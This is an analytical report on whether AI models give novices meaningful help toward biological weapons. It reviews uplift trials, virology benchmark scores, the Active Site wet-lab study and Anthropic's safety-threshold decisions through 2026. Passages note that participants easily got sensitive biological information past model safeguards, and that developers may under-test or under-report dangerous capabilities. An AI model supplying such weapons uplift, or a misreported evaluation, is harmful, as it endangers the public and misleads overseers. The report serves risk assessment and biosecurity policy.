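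James Revill and Catherine Jefferson found that information technology had eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge, but that analysts who neglect the rest get a distorted picture of the threat. Their position is between the two camps and seems to me to fit the evidence best, though it doesn't settle any dates.

### Can secret evidence justify a law?

1a3orn granted that Anthropic's statements were "more than zero evidence" about future open models, but objected that nobody outside the company could see the reasoning behind them. In its post, Anthropic didn't say what a "small" effect was, how confident it felt about the next few years, or even who had written the post. 1a3orn thought this was about as good a basis for policy as "I know a guy who said this, and he seemed pretty smart."

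A SecureBio employee, who disclosed being funded by Open Philanthropy, a large charitable foundation, replied in the comments that researchers in this field often hold evidence too dangerous to publish. A realistic account of how a non-expert could succeed, for example, might help someone do it. The commenter wrote that these researchers' views make more sense as the product of both what they can share and what they can't, but acknowledged that outsiders can't correct a researcher who has misread a secret example. Dance reports in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* that Esvelt has continued to withhold some of his chatbot conversations because of the risk of misuse.

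The reply was that secrecy should raise the standard of proof, and that an organization seeking a law based on information it won't reveal must be "absolutely above reproach" in its reasoning, funding and freedom from bias. It should also say in advance what would change its mind, and bring in trusted people who disagree and pay them for their time. The SecureBio employee answered that democracies already pass laws about spying and nuclear secrets on the basis of what intelligence agencies know. Someone else brought up the mistaken intelligence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

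I find the rejoinder stronger, mainly because much of what 1a3orn wanted to know was harmless. The danger of publication justifies withholding the questions and answers, but not the design of the study. Anthropic could have said whether anyone had searched the internet for the same answers, and for how long, without revealing any of the questions.

Anthropic partly met the demand. It briefed officials privately in 2023 and called for impartial organizations to do the testing, and its 2025 post described the design of its later trials. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* recommends that the US government help independent evaluators get meaningful access to the most advanced models, which some developers already grant. Outside evaluators could keep dangerous details private and still tell the public whether a company's conclusion was sound. Gryphon partly filled this role in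 2023, but it was Anthropic's contractor, and no skeptic had seen its results.

### Who benefits from the warning?

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it stood to gain if its warning persuaded lawmakers that open models could help terrorists and should be restricted. Restrictions would leave it with fewer competitors, because a small firm that can't afford to train a model can still build a product on one that someone else has released. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* put the cost of the computing for Meta's Llama 2 models at around $6 million in early 2024 prices.

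In 2023, 1a3orn questioned the motives of a funder, Open Philanthropy, rather than those of the companies. Open Philanthropy had paid for much of the research in the chain of citations, including about $1.4 million for SecureBio, where some of Esvelt's coauthors worked. 1a3orn suggested that the foundation might have been sincerely curious and unlucky, paying for experiments that happened to lack control groups, or that it might have wanted "science" good enough for a footnote in a policy paper that had already reached its conclusion. The foundation was close to the effective altruism movement, and on a forum for that movement, one reader commenting on the post *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism* insisted that the community should not ignore the accusation.

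Several people answered it. An employee of another organization that Open Philanthropy supported said that, as far as they knew, the foundation had never asked the organization to work on anything specific in a year and a half. A commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also funded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The paper 1a3orn had cited for the blocker principle was by a researcher there, almost certainly Montague, so the foundation's money had also supported one of the skeptics' best arguments.

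In 2025, Vice President Vance suspected that companies asking for regulation wanted to crush competitors. That suspicion is hard to test, and Amodei's requests to the Senate fit it only partly. The safety tests he asked for would have delayed Anthropic's own models too, but the tighter obligations he wanted for large open models would have fallen on the open models most likely to compete with Anthropic's.

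In a September 2025 post, Anthropic denied "alarmism," described the danger as low-probability but high-impact, and said its own staff disagreed about how large it was. It also noted that every safety framework published by a leading AI company mentions biological risk. None of these points rebuts the charge of commercial motive, since those companies might share an interest in keeping newcomers out.

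Companies can also have an interest in playing down the risk. *How to solve AI biosecurity* describes a December 2024 review which concluded that current language models and biological tools did not pose an immediate risk. Researchers from Mistral AI, a company that releases open-weight models, helped write the review. A motive is not a reason to dismiss either the review or Anthropic's claims, but it is a good reason to ask for better evidence, which leads back to the objection about secrecy.

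### Doubts about 2023 and doubts about the forecast

Much of the 2023 argument was about existing models, on which the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Anthropic called the effects of its models "likely small today." The policy paper that 1a3orn criticized said in a footnote that it did not claim existing models were too risky to release. When commenters pointed this out, a reply apparently from 1a3orn conceded that the essay should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models, but called the paper slippery on the subject. The paper declined in its footnote to predict how risky the next generation would be, while its main text called it "prudent to assume" that the next generation could bring extreme risks.

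The substitution objection mostly concerned the present. It showed that nobody had demonstrated uplift in 2023, which did not rule out someone doing so by 2026. The secrecy objection applied more directly to the forecast, because Anthropic hadn't published, among other things, the rate of improvement that Amodei extrapolated from. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Montague doubted the forecast itself. If the real obstacle is practical skill or real-world testing, a better chatbot in 2026 would not overcome it either.

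Some supporters of open models conceded early that AI could be useful for making bioweapons but still supported open models. One wrote under 1a3orn's essay that "AI isn't useful for making bioweapons" was "ultimately a losing argument," because AI was becoming useful for nearly everything. Since paper and electric light are useful to a weapon maker too, this commenter wanted evidence that AI helps with weapons more than it helps with other work, and would have reconsidered if shown it.

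The clearest changes of mind since then have come from companies. *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts that OpenAI rated the biological risk of its models as low or medium in 2024, but by April 2025 considered them close to its "high" level. Opinion among policy specialists has also shifted. At a workshop that the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on in January, several participants stressed that language models can lower knowledge barriers for a wider range of users, including malicious ones. But most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer a month later still worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices, whereas Amodei had warned that many more people might become capable of an attack.

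Ben Ouagrham-Gormley remains unconvinced. She accepts that AI may help experts diagnose problems in their experiments, but she thinks they will still have to solve those problems by hand. She opposes making regulation the first response and would rather have researchers watch what scientists can and can't do with these tools in a real laboratory.

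## Do people with AI do better than people with only the internet?

On written tasks, people with AI models have done better than people with only the internet since at least 2025, writing better plans and answering hard biology questions more accurately. The only large wet-lab trial of this comparison so far used models from mid-2025 and found no clear advantage for people with AI. Anthropic called for this comparison in its July 2023 post and wanted researchers to keep repeating it, because each new generation of models could change the answer.

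### The first comparisons

In 2023, RAND ran a small early comparison with Gryphon's help, which Casagrande described to the Senate forum in December. Teams with similar training planned an attack on paper, some with a leading language model and others with only the internet. The teams with a model planned the operational side significantly better, but not the scientific side. Casagrande suggested that inexperience, as well as the models' mistakes, might explain this, since many participants were new to chatbots and may not have known when and how to ask for help. He expected users to improve with practice.

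RAND's final report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, January 2024), studied 36 participants and found no significant difference between plans written with a model and plans written with only the internet. Groups using one of the two models scored slightly lower than the internet groups, and groups using the other scored slightly higher. The operational advantage in the preliminary result was apparently too small or too uncertain to improve the plans as a whole. The participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, so the study is decent evidence about what an ordinary user could get from a chatbot in 2023, but weaker evidence about the unmitigated models in Amodei's forecast.

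OpenAI published a larger study the same month. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, gave half of each group GPT-4 as well as the internet, and scored their answers to tasks about biological threats on a 10-point scale. OpenAI used a research version of the model so that refusals wouldn't affect the comparison. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts with only the internet. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. None of these differences was statistically significant.

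With about 25 people in each group, though, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the average person with AI outscores nearly 80 percent of the people without it. Both early studies could easily have missed a moderate effect, so they are weak evidence that the models of 2023 gave no uplift. If the pattern in OpenAI's averages was real, GPT-4 gave the most help to people who already knew a lot, whereas Amodei had worried mainly about people who didn't.

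### Anthropic's planning trials

In March 2025, Anthropic reported on small experiments in which its employees and some outside participants planned, in writing only, how to acquire a biological weapon. Groups with either of the two newest Claude models seemed to do better than groups with only the internet. But the best plan by anyone with Claude contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice.

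The result for Claude Opus 4, released that May, was clearer. Participants had up to two days to write a plan, which biodefense experts graded against a detailed rubric. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude without its safeguards. Anthropic found that people with Opus 4 made substantially fewer critical errors and scored much higher, averaging 2.53 times the control group's score according to its safety report for the model.

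A ratio like this depends heavily on how badly the control group did. Going from 10 to 25 percent and going from 39 to 98 percent are both 2.5-fold improvements, but only the second would leave someone with a nearly complete plan. Since nobody can score above 100 percent, a ratio of 2.53 implies that the control group averaged less than 40 percent. The groups were also small. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants, so one unusually good or bad plan could change an average substantially.

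Anthropic later gave a harder task to biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defense. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a difficult virus in the laboratory. Graders scored the protocols on a 96-point rubric and checked for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that 12 participants with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures. Ten with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, and ten with Opus 4.5 in an earlier trial averaged 5.6. The Mythos Preview group's protocols were significantly better than those of six people who had only the internet.

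Anthropic's models probably hadn't become less helpful, even though participants with Opus 4.5 seem to have done better than those with the newer Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, and with ten people per group, chance could easily produce a gap of one failure. Score ratios don't show the trend any more reliably. Participants with Mythos Preview wrote protocols with fewer critical failures than those with Opus 4.5, but they got only about 1.7 times as many points as their control group, compared with 1.97 times for the Opus 4.5 group.

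Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best ones had two critical failures. An average of 4.3 failures out of 18 checks is a pass rate of about 76 percent. If the checks were independent, a protocol with that pass rate would have less than a 1 percent chance of passing all 18. Anthropic had decided in advance to treat an average below 1.8 failures as notable. At 1.8 failures, the pass rate is 90 percent, and the chance of passing every check, on the same assumption, is about 15 percent. Mistakes tend to cluster in the weaker protocols, so the true chances would be somewhat higher.

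Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols by itself, with extra software tools. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, and all five scored at least as well as the typical biologist using the same model. The biologists seem to have added little to what the model could do alone.

Several of Anthropic's 2026 exercises cannot measure uplift because every participant had access to a model. Ten biologists using Mythos Preview and five three-person teams using its successor, Mythos 5, wrote plans for a catastrophic attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic reported significant uplift in a chemical weapons trial that included a control group, but the control group had three people.

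In one exercise, Anthropic paired six biologists with people skilled at using language models. Each pair had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to design a way to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

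The exact order means little because there were only six pairs, and equally good pairs would produce it one time in five. Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, and the specialists did slightly better than the generalists. But the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart, which supports the idea that the model made up for much of the expertise the generalists lacked. No pair in either exercise worked without AI, so nobody knows how large the gap between the groups would have been without it.

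### What the models know

The best-known test of practical knowledge in this field is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has questions, in text and images, about solving problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3, which exceeded forecasters' expectations in April 2025, outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on it, even on questions in their own specialties.

The experts averaged only 22 percent, but this score understates their knowledge. A respondent has to identify every correct statement in a list of 4 to 10, so one mistake can make the whole answer wrong. If every question had five statements and people judged each one independently, a score of 22 percent would mean judging each statement correctly 74 percent of the time. Mythos 5.1 scored 58 percent in September 2026, which would mean about 90 percent per statement. By this estimate, the model clearly knows more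 than the experts, but not two and a half times as much.

Anthropic reported in March 2025 that Claude had gone from below the experts' average to well above it within a year. Its score reached 48 percent with Opus 4.6 and 57 percent with Mythos Preview, then barely changed with Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. It is hard to tell from the scores whether the models' knowledge is growing more slowly or the remaining questions are unusually difficult or ambiguous.

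A model's own score doesn't measure how much it helps people, so Zhang and colleagues compared how 57 novices did on eight sets of biology tasks with and without AI. Ten participants, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered multiple-choice and written questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer problems that involved coding, and each usually did only one. Participants with AI could consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare their answers.

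Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and even the low end of that range is a large effect. On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, the novices with AI did better than the experts, who had the internet but no AI. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which makes the comparison a little unfair to them. A few novices found some of the published questions online. Zhang and colleagues told participants not to look at the answers and stopped collecting data early on the test where this was a serious problem, so it probably does not explain a fourfold difference.

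Most participants (89.6 percent) reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information from the models, despite the safeguards. Yet the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Some novices evidently asked the wrong questions, or received a good answer and replaced it with a worse one.

AI models can also operate specialist biology software, such as programs that design proteins. These tools normally take training to use, so a model that could choose and run them might remove another barrier. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), RAND tested seven AI agents, which are models that can carry out a series of actions on a computer. The agents had to choose suitable tools for various jobs and then try to run two of the tools.

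Many of the seven agents picked the right tool about 80 percent of the time when the question described what the tool should do. All seven did worse when they had to infer the right tool from a realistic research scenario. They could run both programs, but most could not do so consistently, often because they mishandled data or made errors while working unsupervised. Giving an agent more biological detail did not reliably help, so even a knowledgeable user might struggle to predict what instructions it needs.

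Models with private weights often refused the riskier tasks, or a separate filter stopped them, which makes it harder to know what they could have done. Lee and colleagues also had no group of people attempting the tasks without AI. Their results suggest that agents could make these tools easier for non-experts to use, but don't show how much easier.

### In the laboratory

Anthropic ran a wet-lab trial in 2024 with eight people, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It found no sign that Claude helped, but everyone did surprisingly well on the basic procedures Anthropic had chosen, which left little room for Claude to improve the results.

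Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues ran another pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). Ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein fragment, some of them with the help of an AI reasoning model. The group with AI did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant. With ten participants, only a very large difference would have been.

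Britain's AI Security Institute reported a stronger result in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of testing leading models. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute used a real laboratory to test this, which is a better check than an expert's opinion of a document, but writing a feasible protocol is still a planning task. The institute also found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, though this alone does not show how many would have succeeded without it.

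The largest test of hands-on uplift took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. One of its organizers wrote in a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, that the models' high scores on biology tests had left it unclear whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people to find out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

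Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied subjects related to biology, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. All received four hours of training in using language models. Active Site then randomly assigned 77 to use both AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The first group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including those released during the trial, with the filters that normally block dangerous biological answers turned off.

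Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together simulated the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two were measuring small amounts of liquid and measuring genetic material. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

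Only nine people finished all three core tasks, four with AI and five without:

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24–2.62 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | p = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | p = 0.025 |
| Core tasks, statistical model | – | – | 1.32 | 95% interval 0.69–2.35 |
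| A typical task, statistical model | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74–2.62 |

The p-values give the probability of a difference at least this large in the AI group's favor if AI had no effect. By the usual standard of 0.05, the main result was far from significant. The interval around it ranges from a success rate with AI about a quarter of the rate without it to one more than two and a half times as high. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead.

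The organizers made the trial large enough to detect the difference they expected, with about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group finishing the core tasks. That was more optimistic than the median forecast in the survey by Parry and colleagues, and far fewer people succeeded. Given the low success rates, Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a moderate one.

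The secondary results mostly favored AI. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and it grew cells successfully about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. When Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed each step except the final step of assembling DNA. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the overall pattern a positive trend but acknowledges that it was not statistically significant.

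The steps are less independent than a score of 21 out of 22 suggests, because someone who gets stuck early also misses everything that follows. The one significant success rate, for growing cells, excludes people who missed more than a few sessions. It was also one of several comparisons, which raises the chance that at least one would look significant by luck. The two estimates from the statistical model are the best summary of the whole trial because they combine data from all the tasks, but Hong and colleagues devised that analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Together, the results make a modest benefit more likely than none, and make an effect of more than about 2.6 times on a typical task unlikely.

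The Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell AI models, helped pay for the trial, and Anthropic co-sponsored it through the Forum. AI companies might welcome a finding that their products give terrorists little help. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the organizers registered their main measure of success before the trial began, which would have made it hard to bias the result.

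### Why high scores and weak laboratory results can both be true

Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI were four times as accurate as those with only the internet, while Hong and colleagues found that they were no more likely to finish the main task. Both studies used models of about the same generation, so the results differ mostly because the participants had different tasks.

The expert who writes a test question does part of a beginner's work by identifying the problem, describing it in technical language and leaving out what doesn't matter. A beginner in a laboratory may see only that something has gone wrong, and may leave out the detail that would explain it when describing the problem. Partly for this reason, OpenAI introduced a test of 100 everyday laboratory tasks on November 6, 2026. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that real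 work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images, which tests built around pictures chosen for scientific papers may miss.

Beginners also have trouble judging the answers. The AI group in Active Site's trial sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, but heavier users did no better at growing cells than lighter users. Forty percent of the group never uploaded an image, although a photo might have revealed a problem they could not describe. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

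Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This fits the skeptics' argument about tacit knowledge, since a video can show a movement that is hard to put into words. It also weakens the argument a little, because anyone can watch YouTube, and people can evidently learn online some of the skill they would normally learn from a colleague. More than half of the internet group grew cells, which the organizers had expected to be difficult without a teacher.

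The models themselves were often wrong. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. They focused on assembling DNA, which begins with choosing the right pieces and method. That step can be done entirely on a computer, so a language model should have been most useful there.

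Hong and colleagues originally counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had requested several possible pieces, with the right ones among them. Only 12 of the 56 succeeded, about 21 percent, which made poor manual skill look like the main problem. The notebooks showed that of the 60 people who requested any materials, 27 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose approach could have worked, 12 succeeded. That is 41 percent, about twice the rate that the original count implied.

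If all 60 had started with a correct approach and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have assembled the DNA instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, but bad advice still seems to have caused a substantial part of the failure on this task. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that the older models were much worse at handling badly worded requests. They expect that a trial with newer models could find greater uplift.

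Better advice would not remove every obstacle, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable approach still failed. Success on one task was only part of what the trial required, and the trial was easier than a real project. The organizers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some procedures, and let people do the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project, so the success rates overstate what a novice could do alone. But a determined person with more than eight weeks, more practice with AI or help from others might do better than the participants, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

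Anthropic has drawn a similar conclusion from its own tests. Mythos Preview, working alone, scored 81 and 94 percent on two long virology tasks, but none of the biologists who used it wrote a protocol without critical failures. In its June 2026 report on Mythos 5, the company gave less weight to impressive test results because AI tends to do worse in real work than on well-defined tasks. It added that getting the best science out of a model still takes a lot of expertise in the subject and in using language models.

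Nobody seems to have published a wet-lab uplift trial with 2026 models. Repeating Active Site's trial at the same size might not show whether those models help. If 6.6 percent of an internet-only group finished the core tasks again, researchers would need about 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate. They could use fewer people if they gave participants more time or chose tasks that more beginners can finish.

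## What did AI companies conclude about their own models by 2025 and 2026?

AI companies had to judge the danger of their next models from the evidence they had, because they could not wait for better laboratory trials before releasing them. In May 2025, two months before the forecast window opened, Anthropic decided it could no longer rule out that its best model would significantly help someone with basic training make a weapon. Anthropic made its clearest statement that a model could give this kind of help in September 2026, about five weeks after the window closed. Whether Amodei's forecast looks on time or late depends largely on which of those dates counts.

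### What the thresholds meant

Anthropic made these judgments under its Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules it first published in September 2023, two months after the hearing. In the policy, Anthropic promises stricter safeguards for any model that reaches a capability threshold, meaning an ability that would make the model much more dangerous. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards are for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. Until May 2025, Anthropic ran all its models under the weaker ASL-2.

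Two of the thresholds concern weapons. The wording changed between the policy in force in May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), and the one in force when the forecast window closed, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026):

| Threshold | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons (CBRN-3, later CB-1) | A model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | The same help, but only with existing kinds of chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
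| Novel weapons (CBRN-4, later CB-2) | A model can substantially improve the weapons work of a moderately resourced state program that has its own experts | A model can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon |

The known-weapons threshold is close to what Amodei warned the Senate about, because it concerns how many people could do harm. It is easier to meet in one respect, since a model can meet it by helping significantly, without supplying every missing piece. The novel-weapons threshold concerns teams that already have money and recent PhDs, and weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. This is closer to the danger Matheny described to Congress in 2023. Amodei's forecast could come true even if a model never reached the novel-weapons threshold.

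The May 2025 policy also required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough below a threshold. If the company could not, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold.

### The road to ASL-3

In October 2024, Anthropic said it was "substantially closer" to the risks it had warned of. It said it had warned that advanced models "might pose real risks" in cyberattacks and several kinds of weapons within two to three years. This version is broader than the 2023 testimony and much easier to satisfy, because it leaves out the claim that AI could supply all the missing pieces. Anthropic also urged governments to act within eighteen months, by April 2026.

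In March 2025 Anthropic still judged its models to be below the thresholds. Some experts who red-teamed its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, saw improvement in its knowledge of parts of the work, while others thought its plans contained too many critical failures to succeed. Anthropic concluded that its models could not reliably guide a malicious novice through the key practical steps, but were getting closer to needing ASL-3 safeguards.

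Two months later it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Anthropic wrote in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed these safeguards. It called the move a precaution that would let it practice before they became necessary, and said it might relax them if further tests put Opus 4 below the threshold. In September 2025, Anthropic explained that it had applied ASL-3 because Opus 4 had done well enough on its tests that the company could no longer "confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training.

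Anthropic also said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed the next level, ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3 but had not publicly done so. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The objection is fair about the promise, but it casts less doubt on the judgment that Opus 4 didn't need ASL-4, because Anthropic had defined the ability that would trigger that level, though not the safeguards.

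### Failing to rule a danger out, and showing that it exists

Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if it doubles a novice's chance of success. An experiment can rule out that danger only if its whole range of uncertainty lies below a factor of two, and can show that the danger exists only if the whole range lies above two. In Active Site's wet-lab trial, the range for finishing the core tasks ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial could do neither. After such a result, a company that has to prove safety would add safeguards and a skeptic who wants proof of danger would remain unconvinced, and both would be reading the trial correctly.

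Written tests lead to the same impasse for a different reason. Failing an easy exam can be strong evidence that a model is safe, but passing one is very little evidence that it is dangerous. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model could really help a beginner. Perhaps 99 percent of helpful models would pass the exam, but so would 80 percent of the models that help nobody. The tester's estimate should then fall to about half a percent if the model fails, but rise only to about 12 percent if it passes.

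When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it admitted that biology had entered a "zone of ambiguity" (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. But passing those tests was not enough to argue strongly that the risk was high. Wet-lab trials had not settled the question, partly because they take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they end.

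Anthropic had once hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. It now acknowledged that it could not make a strong case to them while it was itself uncertain. A precautionary standard works well when a company is deciding what to do with its own product, because nobody else has to agree, but it is a poor way to convince others that the danger has arrived.

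The ASL-3 decision makes the forecast look more accurate than it was, for the same reason. If Amodei's warning is judged by whether Anthropic could still rule out significant help for novices, it came true about 22 months after he testified, slightly earlier than he predicted. But he had told the senators there was a substantial risk that AI would be able to supply all the missing pieces, and being unable to rule out significant help is a much weaker finding. A company that ran poor tests, or none, could not rule it out either. Anthropic's finding is informative only because its earlier models had failed tests that Opus 4 passed.

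### Did the tests measure the ability to make a weapon?

Three weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4, Epoch AI reviewed what eight companies had published about biological risk. It concluded that the companies' tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. It also thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3, because the danger was still plausible given the test results.

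Epoch AI considered some common tests much more useful than others. It thought SecureBio's virology test was the most informative, because its questions target practical knowledge that people cannot simply look up. In another test, the model has to find errors inserted into published laboratory procedures. A real attacker could read the correct version, so it is unclear what a high score means. A third test, which covers hazardous knowledge, reminded the reviewers of a science quiz.

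The companies' private tests were presumably more realistic, but Epoch AI found that the companies published too little about them for outsiders to judge. Its example was a trial in which participants used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a weapon. Anthropic seems to have set the threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times the score of people with only the internet, and to have assumed that those people would score 25 percent, which would put the threshold at 125 percent. If the scale stops at 100, no model could have crossed it. Epoch AI could not tell whether it does, which supports its complaint, since publishing the scale's range would not help an attacker.

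The Opus 4 group scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, about half of what the threshold apparently required. By Anthropic's own measure, the trial did not show significant additional risk. The company still applied ASL-3, consistent with a policy that required it to prove safety.

Epoch AI also noted two objections that the tests did not fully address. The first was that the work requires physical skill. Epoch AI suspected that skeptics overstate this obstacle, because virologists do not treat it as much more important than others. The second was that the work requires a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed. People more worried about AI could reply that many people already work in such laboratories. Epoch AI wanted physical trials, perhaps every six months, but expected some doubt to remain even after them.

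Epoch AI also pointed out that companies have a reason to test weakly or report less than they find, because a worrying result means extra safeguards and delay. Skeptics of Anthropic had suspected the opposite, that it would exaggerate the danger to burden its competitors. The published material does not show which incentive was stronger. Epoch AI preferred to rely more on outside bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

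### Anthropic's verdicts in 2026

By June 2026, when it released Mythos 5, Anthropic was treating its strongest models as having reached the known-weapons threshold, although it had still not shown that they had. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Mythos 5 to make such weapons.

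On September 1, Anthropic used firmer language about Mythos 5.1. It judged that the model "has CB-1 capabilities" and explained that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon. This was the first time in this sequence that the company said a model had the ability, rather than only promising to act as if it did. Even so, the explanation is weaker than the policy's threshold, which requires significant help with making or obtaining a weapon and using it. The summary mentions only meaningful help with making one. In its safety report for Claude Opus 5.5 later that month, Anthropic returned to the more cautious wording and treated that model as having reached the known-weapons threshold.

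On May 26, about two weeks before the release of Mythos 5, Anthropic changed its definition of the novel-weapons threshold, which had become the harder question. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording was about assisting moderately resourced teams backed by experts, while the new wording requires a model to replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic described the change as a clarification. In a footnote to the policy, it suggested imagining a world with only the best AI models of 2023, the year Gryphon tested Claude, to judge whether a team would otherwise need those specialists.

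Anthropic then judged that Mythos 5 was below the revised threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors." That sounds much like the old definition, but the comparison is inconclusive because the summary does not specify how destructive a weapon those actors could make with the model's help. Still, a reader who knows only that Mythos 5 fell below the threshold could easily miss how capable Anthropic thought it was.

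Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty." *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, published by a group called MCNAIR, agreed but criticized the evidence. Most of the judgment rested on work that fewer than ten experts may have done, and only three assessed chemical weapons. The reviewers estimated that human participants in one automated test had two to ten times as many resources as the model, so the model might have performed below its best. They were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although it had given outsiders an early version to check for other dangers.

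In November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 to approved organizations and Fable 5.2, a version of the same model with stronger biology safeguards, to the public (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). It judged that the new model was still below the novel-weapons threshold. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed but doubted that tests like these would detect a sudden jump in capability in advance.

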